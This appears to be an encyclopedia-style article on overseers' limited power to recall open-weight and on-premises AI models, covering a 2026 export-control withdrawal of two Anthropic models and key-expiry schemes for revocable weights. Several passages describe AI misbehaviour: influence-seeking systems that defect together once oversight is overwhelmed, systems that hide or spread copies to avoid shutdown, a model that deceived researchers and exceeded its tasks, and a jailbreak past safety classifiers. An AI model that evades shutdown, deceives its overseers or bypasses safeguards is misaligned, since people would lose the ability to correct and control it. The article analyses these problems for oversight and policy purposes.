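# Open-weight models and deployed copies that no overseer can recall

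## What can be switched off, and by whom

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it behaves. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models private and let users reach those models over a network. A developer that finds a serious fault after release can repair the model or shut it down for everyone if it runs only on servers the developer controls, but no single party can do either once strangers have saved the weights to their own disks.

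Several arrangements lie between those two cases. An overseer (anyone with a claim to correct or stop an AI system, such as a developer, a business that deploys it, or a government) often has power over only some copies. The overseer's reach is the share of copies, or of use, that it can disable in practice.

### Why the file and the hardware are enough

A language model can answer a prompt without using its developer's servers. Software converts the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. It picks a fragment, appends it and repeats the calculation. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which reviewed open-weight models for the White House in 2024, noted that a model's architecture matters as well as its weights, but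 developers who release weights usually publish the code for running them too. If that code includes a request to the developer's servers, whoever holds the file can remove it.

The holder needs hardware to run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A disk of that size is cheap, but a computer must keep the weights in fast memory to answer at a useful speed, and for a model this large that requires a group of specialised chips. Smaller models run on a gaming PC. Holders can also shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation) or by removing some weights (pruning). The result is a derivative, a new model built from released weights by further training, compression or merging.

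Here, a copy is one stored set of weights, and a running instance is a copy running on hardware. Shutting down the hardware ends the instance, but the copy remains on disk, and its holder can start it again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible because nobody can roll back all the existing copies once the public can download a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, noting that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework is partly the work of Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own GLM models, so the point is not simply criticism from a rival of open-weight developers.

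### Four places a copy can run

Developers have the most control over a model when it runs on their own servers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do there: monitor use, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, revoke a user's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Some of those safeguards are filters, which are programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Filters are separate from the weights, so someone who downloads the weights does not get the filters with them. A government that wants to stop a model hosted this way needs to order only one company to do so. However, Tse and colleagues observe that providers get only a narrow view of what their customers finally do with the model.

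Some businesses want to run a closed model in a cloud they already use or on machines in their own building. The developer then lets a contracted partner run the model, and the partner's administrators can stop it at once. Whether the developer can also stop it depends on the contract and the technical controls it built in. It may hold a key that the weights need in order to load, or it may have only a right to sue. Updates and new filters take effect when the partner installs them. Monitoring tends to be reduced the most, because customers often choose these arrangements to keep their data to themselves.

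With open weights, a hosting company can run the model without the developer's help. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot still planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations host and modify K3. Those hosts could cut off their customers, see what they ask, and push repairs to them, but Moonshot could not. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor and shut down before weights become downloadable, but that none of these interventions exist afterwards. This is accurate for the developer but too pessimistic about overseers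 in general, because an independent host holds most of the same powers over its own customers.

Because there are many hosts, a customer refused by one can try another, and a fix spreads only as fast as each host adopts it. Still, a government that can put pressure on the largest hosts may affect a great deal of use, even if those hosts hold very few of the copies. NTIA pointed out that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, and that this affects how well legal demands can work.

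Only the person who controls a private machine can stop a model running on it, unless the police seize the machine or an intruder breaks into it. The developer can no longer control access to that copy, update it, monitor its use or filter what goes in and out. Safety training is stored in the weights, so it is copied with them, but it can be removed. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid it in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete a model. Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders many casual wrongdoers but does little to stop motivated people, who can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Some releases have no central site that could delete them. The French company Mistral AI, for example, published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, which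 lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another.

The isolation that keeps an overseer from switching these models off is also one reason people want them. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep patient records on its premises, and no outside company can withdraw a tool the hospital depends on.

### Safety in numbers

Stopping one misbehaving AI system is a fairly ordinary task for whoever runs it, but stopping many at once is not. Here, "collective sanction" means shutting down, restricting or retraining many misbehaving AI systems together. The need for it comes from a worry that sociologists first worked out for human crowds.

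In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled riots by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. Suppose a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and so on until all hundred are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow. If thresholds are written as shares of the crowd, F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and a share r is rioting now, then F(r) will riot next, and the crowd settles where F(r) = r. Thresholds depend partly on fear of arrest, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a larger riot.

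AI systems could in principle be in a similar position. A system that would gain by departing from its instructions might hold back while it is alone, because its operator would notice and shut it down. If many others depart at the same time and the operators cannot keep up, it no longer has that reason to hold back. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe of roughly this kind in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. Christiano supposed that training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so helps them gain it. People would catch and correct isolated failures. But at a moment of stress, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems might fail and upset the conditions in which others operate, and the failures could spread until people were unable to recover. Christiano called this a correlated automation failure. The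 systems would not need to conspire, because each one's reasons for behaving well would disappear at about the same time.

A crowd protects rioters because police arrest people one by one. Instances of a hosted model get no such protection from numbers alone, because a developer with a single switch can stop a million of them as easily as one. Numbers begin to give some protection when many people or organizations hold copies and each copy has to be shut down separately.

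Copies of a model with identical weights tend to respond alike to similar conditions, unlike the rioters in Granovetter's model, who differ from one another. The copies may therefore all misbehave together or not at all. Derivative models vary more, which could make a simultaneous failure less likely, but it also means that no single switch can shut them all down.

The problem can arise from a shared accident, without any influence-seeking. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications rely on a few open base models, an unresolved flaw in one of them, such as an ability to game monitoring, can produce correlated and cascading failures. They still leave loss of control out of their framework because, they argue, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That may be a fair reading of the evidence on how likely loss of control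 is, but whether anyone could respond to it depends on where the copies are.

### What a sanction can do

Removal is the simplest sanction. Someone stops the running instances and, if they are to stay stopped, deletes the copies. A developer can do this on its own servers and check that it worked. Elsewhere, an overseer may get someone who holds a copy to delete it, but will struggle to confirm that no backup exists.

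Correction changes what the system does, through retraining or a new filter, but leaves it running. Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all users, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt one. Adoption is probably lowest where the fix matters most, since people exploiting a fault have good reason to keep the old version.

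An overseer can also leave the weights alone and deny a system resources such as rented chips, a network connection, payment accounts and passwords to other services. This can work against copies that nobody can delete, provided they depend on something that somebody controls. A very large model that needs a data centre is vulnerable to this, as is an AI agent that needs a bank account, but a small model running offline on a laptop is not.

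Deterrence acts on those who have not yet misbehaved, and it works only if they foresee the sanction, mind it and think it likely. A hosting company with an office and assets can plainly be deterred, but it is much less clear whether AI systems can. A system that avoids shutdown might respond to the threat of it, but would also have a motive to hide or spread copies of itself. A system indifferent to shutdown would have less of that motive, but the threat would not deter it. Large numbers of systems also weaken deterrence more than any other function of a sanction. An overseer who can stop only half of the misbehaving systems still removes about that many, but an even chance of escape may be enough for every one of them to take the risk.

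### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The limits on what overseers can switch off matter more because the models beyond their reach are capable. Open-weight models have been only a short time behind closed ones for some time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, judged that the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

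*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones at the end of 2026. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model, using an index that puts models of different dates on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

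The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap looks wider in hacking and computer defence. Barry puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.3's predecessor and DeepSeek V4-Pro and put them four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

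All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap to the best model in existence is probably larger. A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 test in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips catch up with the frontier within a year.

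An overseer can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate roughly how long shutting down a closed model will keep its capabilities out of public reach. Anthropic withdrew two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide in June 2026. Raschka's dates imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5 did, and anyone has been able to download it since November.

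## Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two most powerful models away from foreigners, and within hours Anthropic switched them off for all customers worldwide. Nearly all the circumstances favoured the overseer. The case shows what a central off switch can do and why some people would prefer that nobody had one.

### From launch to return

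Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and released it to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are AI-based filters that block anything that looks like hacking.

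Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past those classifiers (a "jailbreak"). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. At 9:26 that evening, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon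 Web Services incident* (2026), a log of cloud outages, preserves the notice and its time.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick said the controls were lifted because Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

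### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's order covered foreigners abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but it did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough.

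Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which is highly critical of the directive, points out that people register for services like Anthropic's without stating their nationality and can easily disguise their location. Many people also used Fable 5 inside another company's product. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that a foreign employee or contractor might reach the model through an internal tool or an automated workflow. To comply without withdrawing the models from everyone, Anthropic would have needed to know a good deal about its customers' staff, and perhaps about their customers too.

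Anthropic could withdraw some models while keeping others running, as it did with the older Claude Opus 4.8, but it could not separate users by nationality. The partial permission of 26 June avoided this problem by naming organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations, so nobody had to check the nationality of their staff.

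### Cutting off the clouds

Many businesses reach Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, so Anthropic also needed those partners to stop offering the withdrawn models. Amazon did so on request. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that Microsoft Foundry and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot lost Fable 5 at the same time as Bedrock, and that running sessions began to fail.

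GitLab and Vercel offered Fable 5 through their own products but did not have its weights, so they could not have kept it running for their users after Anthropic withdrew it. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, had built the model into its chat assistant. Its incident record, *2026-06-13* (2026), describes errors for everyone who tried to use the model there until engineers removed it from the menu. Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return.

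Anthropic restored access through the same chain. It brought Fable 5 back on its own services first and promised to re-enable it on the three clouds as quickly as possible. Access through Bedrock returned in less than a day. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), from the IT company Classmethod, records a successful test on 1 July.

### What stopped and what did not

The shutdown stopped access to Fable 5 but did not destroy the model. Vercel's notice *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) describes it as the same model that customers had used between 9 and 12 June, with updated classifiers. Anthropic kept the weights throughout the ban and could have started serving them again at any point, though doing so would have broken the law.

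Because Anthropic kept the weights, it could also fix the fault centrally. It trained a new classifier and reported that, in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. Every user got the classifier along with the model, so everyone also has harmless coding requests blocked more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

The order also left the hacking skill at issue within reach. Anthropic tested several weaker models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that some, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. Every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the test covered only what Amazon's researchers had drawn out of Fable 5. Officials had reason to worry about what a better jailbreak might draw out, since the full abilities of Mythos lay behind the same classifiers.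 Still, withdrawing one model mostly inconveniences its customers if a rival model can do the same thing.

### Conditions that made it work

Anthropic could enforce the shutdown because customers never held the weights. The models ran on servers owned by Anthropic and a few contracted partners, all American companies, so the US government could put pressure on every one of them. AWS cut off customers in all its regions, including those outside the United States. If a cloud company in an unfriendly country had been running Fable 5 on its own machines, Lutnick would have had to rely on Anthropic's contract with that company or on another government's goodwill.

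Anthropic also obeyed, though Bove cites a Politico report that earlier in the week the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. It gave way once refusal could mean prosecution. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and an open fight with Washington would not have helped the offering. A developer with less to lose, or one beyond the reach of American courts, might have kept the servers running.

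Developers sometimes stop a model without being ordered to, though this is much easier before customers have it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model tried to deceive the company's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face.

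Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so customers could give it up fairly easily. The consultancy Forrester judged in *Total Recall* that most enterprises had not yet built it into their systems in any meaningful way, and that those that had could go back to Opus 4.8. A government would find it much harder to withdraw a model that banks and hospitals had depended on for a year, particularly if older versions shared the fault and had to be withdrawn too.

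### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic complied under protest. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, it described a narrow jailbreak in which a user asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known. It thought no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. It also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

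David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest early version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays his account that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or pull the model. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. Kessler declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand (S&P Global, 2026).

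The two accounts conflict on how serious the jailbreak was, and Anthropic has published more to support its side. That does not settle whether the order was reasonable when it was issued. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a lawyer, Loveless, defends the order by arguing that officials who suspect a dangerous export should stop it first and debate the technical merits later. On this view, waiting several weeks for agreement would have left the model available to any foreign hacker who knew the jailbreak.

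### Is using a model an export?

Export controls normally govern things that cross a border or change hands, such as chips, machinery and source code. Lutnick applied them to people querying a model that stayed in place. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule and inviting comment.

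A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

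Commerce could answer that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer, because a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, which is called distillation. The *Review* finds the argument unconvincing, because engineers can also, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the definition of a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests instead that some individual answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

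A control on the weights alone would have had a stronger legal basis but achieved much less. It would have applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the fault, but not to ordinary users.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Specialists doubted the order's legal authority, but it had already taken effect because Anthropic obeyed it within hours.

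### The case against an off switch

An off switch is itself a hazard if a doubtful order can trigger it as easily as a sound one. Whoever controls it can stop a safe model as quickly as a dangerous one, and users lose the model before anyone has examined the reasons.

There were grounds to suspect the government's motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether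 the motive was a campaign against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

Some evidence suggests that the government acted out of caution. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that others besides Amazon warned officials about the models, and that OpenAI limited its own GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the government's request. But critics do not have to prove spite, because the same letter would have shut down the same models even if spite had been the only motive. Kessler told Congress that licence decisions need sign-off from other departments but such letters do not.

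The government also keeps this power after the order ends. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Kessler told lawmakers that AI companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models' spread if they do not follow the president's voluntary review process. A developer that expects a letter like the one Anthropic received may give way to the government on matters that have little to do with safety.

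Defenders of a switch can reply that mistakes made with it can be reversed, unlike the release of open weights. Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks, essentially unchanged. On this view, the problem was the lack of rules. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write meaningful standards and a defined process.

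This is a good reply, but outside assessment takes time, and the cases that most need a switch may not allow any. A law could permit a brief emergency shutdown that lapses unless officials give reasons and a court or independent panel agrees. This would limit the damage from a bad order but would not prevent one.

It would do less for people outside the United States, who also lost Fable 5 but can't vote there. Some European lawmakers called the episode proof that the EU needs its own AI. An open-weight model on a customer's own machines would protect the customer from the US government in the same way, but each customer who chose one for that reason would reduce every overseer's control. Immediately after the withdrawal, however, Vercel directed its users to Anthropic's other models, and GitLab told its users to pick another model from the menu.

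## Closed models running on customers' own machines

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because its customers never held the weights. But some customers of closed models keep the weights on their own machines. They are mostly governments, banks and other organisations that cannot send their data to an outside cloud. A developer might have little more power to recall these copies than to recall an open-weight release, although there are far fewer of them and the developer knows where each one is.

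### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft on the installation, and scientists at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would also use the model.

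*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reports that an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the model weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reproduces the passage. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the supercomputer was running the model o3 on a classified network by the end of August.

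The copy of o3 sits on a government machine, and the laboratory's staff can stop it whenever they like. OpenAI has not announced a way to shut it down remotely, and a classified network would leave the company no ordinary connection for doing so. OpenAI did promise a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. If those researchers found a dangerous flaw in o3, they would have to persuade the laboratory to act. If the laboratory refused, OpenAI could sue, if the contract allows it, or decline to supply newer models. Withholding newer models is probably the stronger threat, because o3 is now well behind the frontier.

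The US government still controls this copy, because the laboratory works for it. In June 2026 the government could force a developer to withdraw a model, but OpenAI has no evident way to force the government to withdraw the one at Los Alamos. This would matter if OpenAI objected to how the laboratory used the model, much as Anthropic objected to the use of its models in autonomous weapons, but it hardly matters while both OpenAI and the government want a fault fixed.

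### Gemini with and without a connection

Google sells its Gemini models for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in other people's data centres. Shirodkar announced the plan in April 2025 in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*. Customers can run the system connected to Google or "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks. The air-gapped version with Gemini went on general sale that August, while the connected version was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The US government has authorised the air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret work.

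Google manages the software in the connected version, so it can presumably withdraw a model over the same link that carries updates. Who controls the hardware is less clear. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes it as the customer's own, but Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes dedicated machines that Google manages. In either case, the customer can disconnect the machines, and whether Gemini then stops depends on how long the software will run without a connection to Google.

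An air-gapped site has no outside network connection. Google supplies the hardware that holds the weights, and the customer keeps it on its own premises. Whoever operates the site can stop the model, but Google would have to ask the customer to stop it or to let a technician in. Google has named three Singaporean government bodies among the early customers for on-premises Gemini. If one of them runs the air-gapped version and the US government orders Google to cut off foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June, Google could comply only with Singapore's help.

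In April 2026 Google offered its latest Gemini Flash models to connected customers, having already supported them for air-gapped ones. The same month the hosting company Cirrascale began offering Gemini from its own data centres, both connected and air-gapped, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). When a customer rents from Cirrascale, Google can also ask Cirrascale to shut down the machines, which Cirrascale could do even if the customer objected.

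Google also protects the weights from the owners of the machines they run on. Some of the Nvidia chips that run Gemini offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. According to Hecht, in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, this hides a customer's prompts and lets the model's owner guard against unauthorised access and tampering. It should make the weights hard to copy, but the model may still keep running on the customer's machine.

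### Claude on Amazon's machines

Anthropic was slower to let its models run on customers' premises. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), published on 2 December, announced the first Claude models to do so. They run in AWS AI Factories, where the customer provides space and power and AWS installs and operates the computers. Amazon listed the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the interested organisations. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

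When AWS (2025) launched AI Factories a year earlier, it promised customers "complete separation and operating independence". Prompts and answers do stay in the building, but Business Quarter notes that each site remains tied to a parent AWS region for its management. KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026), a German analysis, found nothing from AWS or Anthropic that describes a site running without an outside connection, or that suggests customers own the weights or may take them away. It concludes that a customer could not carry on if the supplier became unwilling or legally unable to continue. That is probably right, because the factories deliver Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and AWS removed Fable 5 from Bedrock worldwide in June.

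AWS and Anthropic are much less able to monitor a model on a customer's machines than to stop it. AWS has built new security hardware, Nitro v7, that is meant to keep its own staff and the model's developer away from customers' data. Сизов (2026) reports in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that Amazon calls this one reason Anthropic agreed to on-site deployment at all. KIberblick looked for an independent audit of the protection and found none. If the hardware works as described, Anthropic will not see a model misbehaving inside a bank, and will have to hear about it from the bank or notice the same fault elsewhere.

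### How to make weights revocable

A vendor can keep control of a model on a machine it cannot touch if the model regularly needs something that only the vendor supplies. An encryption key can serve this purpose. The arrangement works as follows:

1. The vendor encrypts the weights and delivers the encrypted file. Without the key, the file is noise, and the customer may make as many backups of it as it likes.
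2. The customer starts the vendor's software in a protected area of the chip, whose memory the customer cannot read. The chip computes a fingerprint of that software, called a measurement, which would change if anyone altered a line of the code.
3. The chip signs the measurement with a secret that its manufacturer built in, and sends the result to the vendor's key server. This is attestation. The server first supplies a random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
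4. The server checks the signature, compares the measurement with a list of approved software, and looks up whether the customer is still entitled to the model. If everything is in order, it sends a key that only the protected area can unlock, together with an expiry time.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and begins answering prompts. It must attest again to get a later expiry time. If the server refuses, the software runs until the time it already has, then erases the key and the decrypted weights.

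A key that decrypts a file will always decrypt it, so expiry is only a rule in the vendor's software. Attestation matters because it gives the vendor evidence that the machine is running that software and that the customer has not removed the rule. The software also needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back.

The vendor can use the same check to enforce repairs. When it finds a fault, it can take the old software off the approved list, and every site must then install the corrected version to renew. Users of open-weight models, by contrast, can ignore a fix. If the safety filters are part of the measured software, the customer cannot remove them without losing the key.

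### A 24-hour key

Suppose a bank runs a closed model under this scheme. Each key lasts 24 hours, and the bank's machine renews it at 9am and 9pm. At 3pm on Tuesday the vendor learns that the model has a serious fault.

The vendor first sends an instruction to stop, and a willing bank obeys within minutes. If the bank refuses or blocks the message, the vendor falls back on the key. The machine last renewed at 9am on Tuesday, so it may run until 9am on Wednesday. At 9pm on Tuesday it requests another day, and the server rejects the request. The software erases the weights from memory at 9am on Wednesday, 18 hours after the vendor decided to stop the model.

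If a key lasts L hours and the machine renews it every r hours, a customer who refuses to give up the model can keep using it for between L − r and L hours after the vendor decides to withdraw permission. The model is also guaranteed to keep running through a key server outage of up to L − r hours. Both periods come from the time left on the last key, because the machine can't distinguish a withdrawal of permission from a server failure.

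| Key lasts | Machine renews | Forced stop comes after | Outage the customer is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | every 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | every 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | every hour | 23 to 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 90 days | every 30 days | 60 to 90 days | 60 days |

The scheme suits collective sanction because one server can refuse every site. If a thousand sites hold 24-hour keys and renew them every 12 hours at scattered times, none has to stop in the first 12 hours after a general refusal. About half have stopped after 18 hours, and all have stopped after 24. The vendor does not have to find or enter any building, or check that anyone has deleted a file. But a government can order the key server shut, or a criminal can attack it, and a failure of more than a day would stop every site, whether or not its model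 was at fault.

### Sites without a connection

A disconnected site cannot renew its key every 12 hours, because somebody has to carry the messages. If someone visits every 30 days, the vendor might issue 90-day keys so that a missed visit or two doesn't shut the model down. The model would then keep running for two to three months after the vendor decided to stop renewing. That is close to the recent lag between the best closed and open-weight models, so by the time the key expired, anyone might be able to download a model about as capable.

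Attestation is also difficult at classified sites because it requires sending messages out of the network. Security staff usually restrict outgoing data far more than incoming data, and a security officer would have to approve every report. The vendor could instead install a sealed key server on the site and load it with a few months of permissions. This avoids outgoing messages, but the vendor cannot cancel permissions already on the server. If the customer runs the server and decides what it approves, the vendor loses the control that the scheme was meant to provide.

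An isolated machine's clock is also harder to trust. The machine can't check the time with the vendor, as a connected one can, so it has to rely on a clock inside its own hardware, which the customer has months to tamper with.

### What customers will accept

Customers' reluctance may be a bigger obstacle to expiring keys than the technical problems. Organisations buy on-site models largely for control, and an expiring key returns some of that control to the vendor. They also come to rely on the models quickly. Gary Grider of Los Alamos told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." A laboratory that maintains nuclear weapons is unlikely to accept a model that stops working if the vendor declines to renew its key.

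Such a customer can bargain for longer-lasting keys, a notice period, or a spare key that a third party holds in case the vendor goes bankrupt. Each of these weakens the switch, and a spare key weakens it most because the model could keep running even after the vendor refuses renewal. A better compromise might be to let an independent panel decide disputed refusals, with the customer still receiving short-lived keys in the meantime. But the model would keep running during the dispute, which is hard to accept if the reason for stopping it is urgent.

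Some customers can switch to open models. In June 2026 the software company Palantir began offering US agencies Nvidia's open Nemotron models on isolated systems. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that agencies can train the models on their own data and keep ownership of the results, including the weights. Neither company needs to hold a key. KIberblick similarly advises anyone who must be able to continue without the supplier to use an open model. A vendor of closed models that insists on keys that expire very quickly may lose the customers it most wants to be able to stop.

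### When the protection fails

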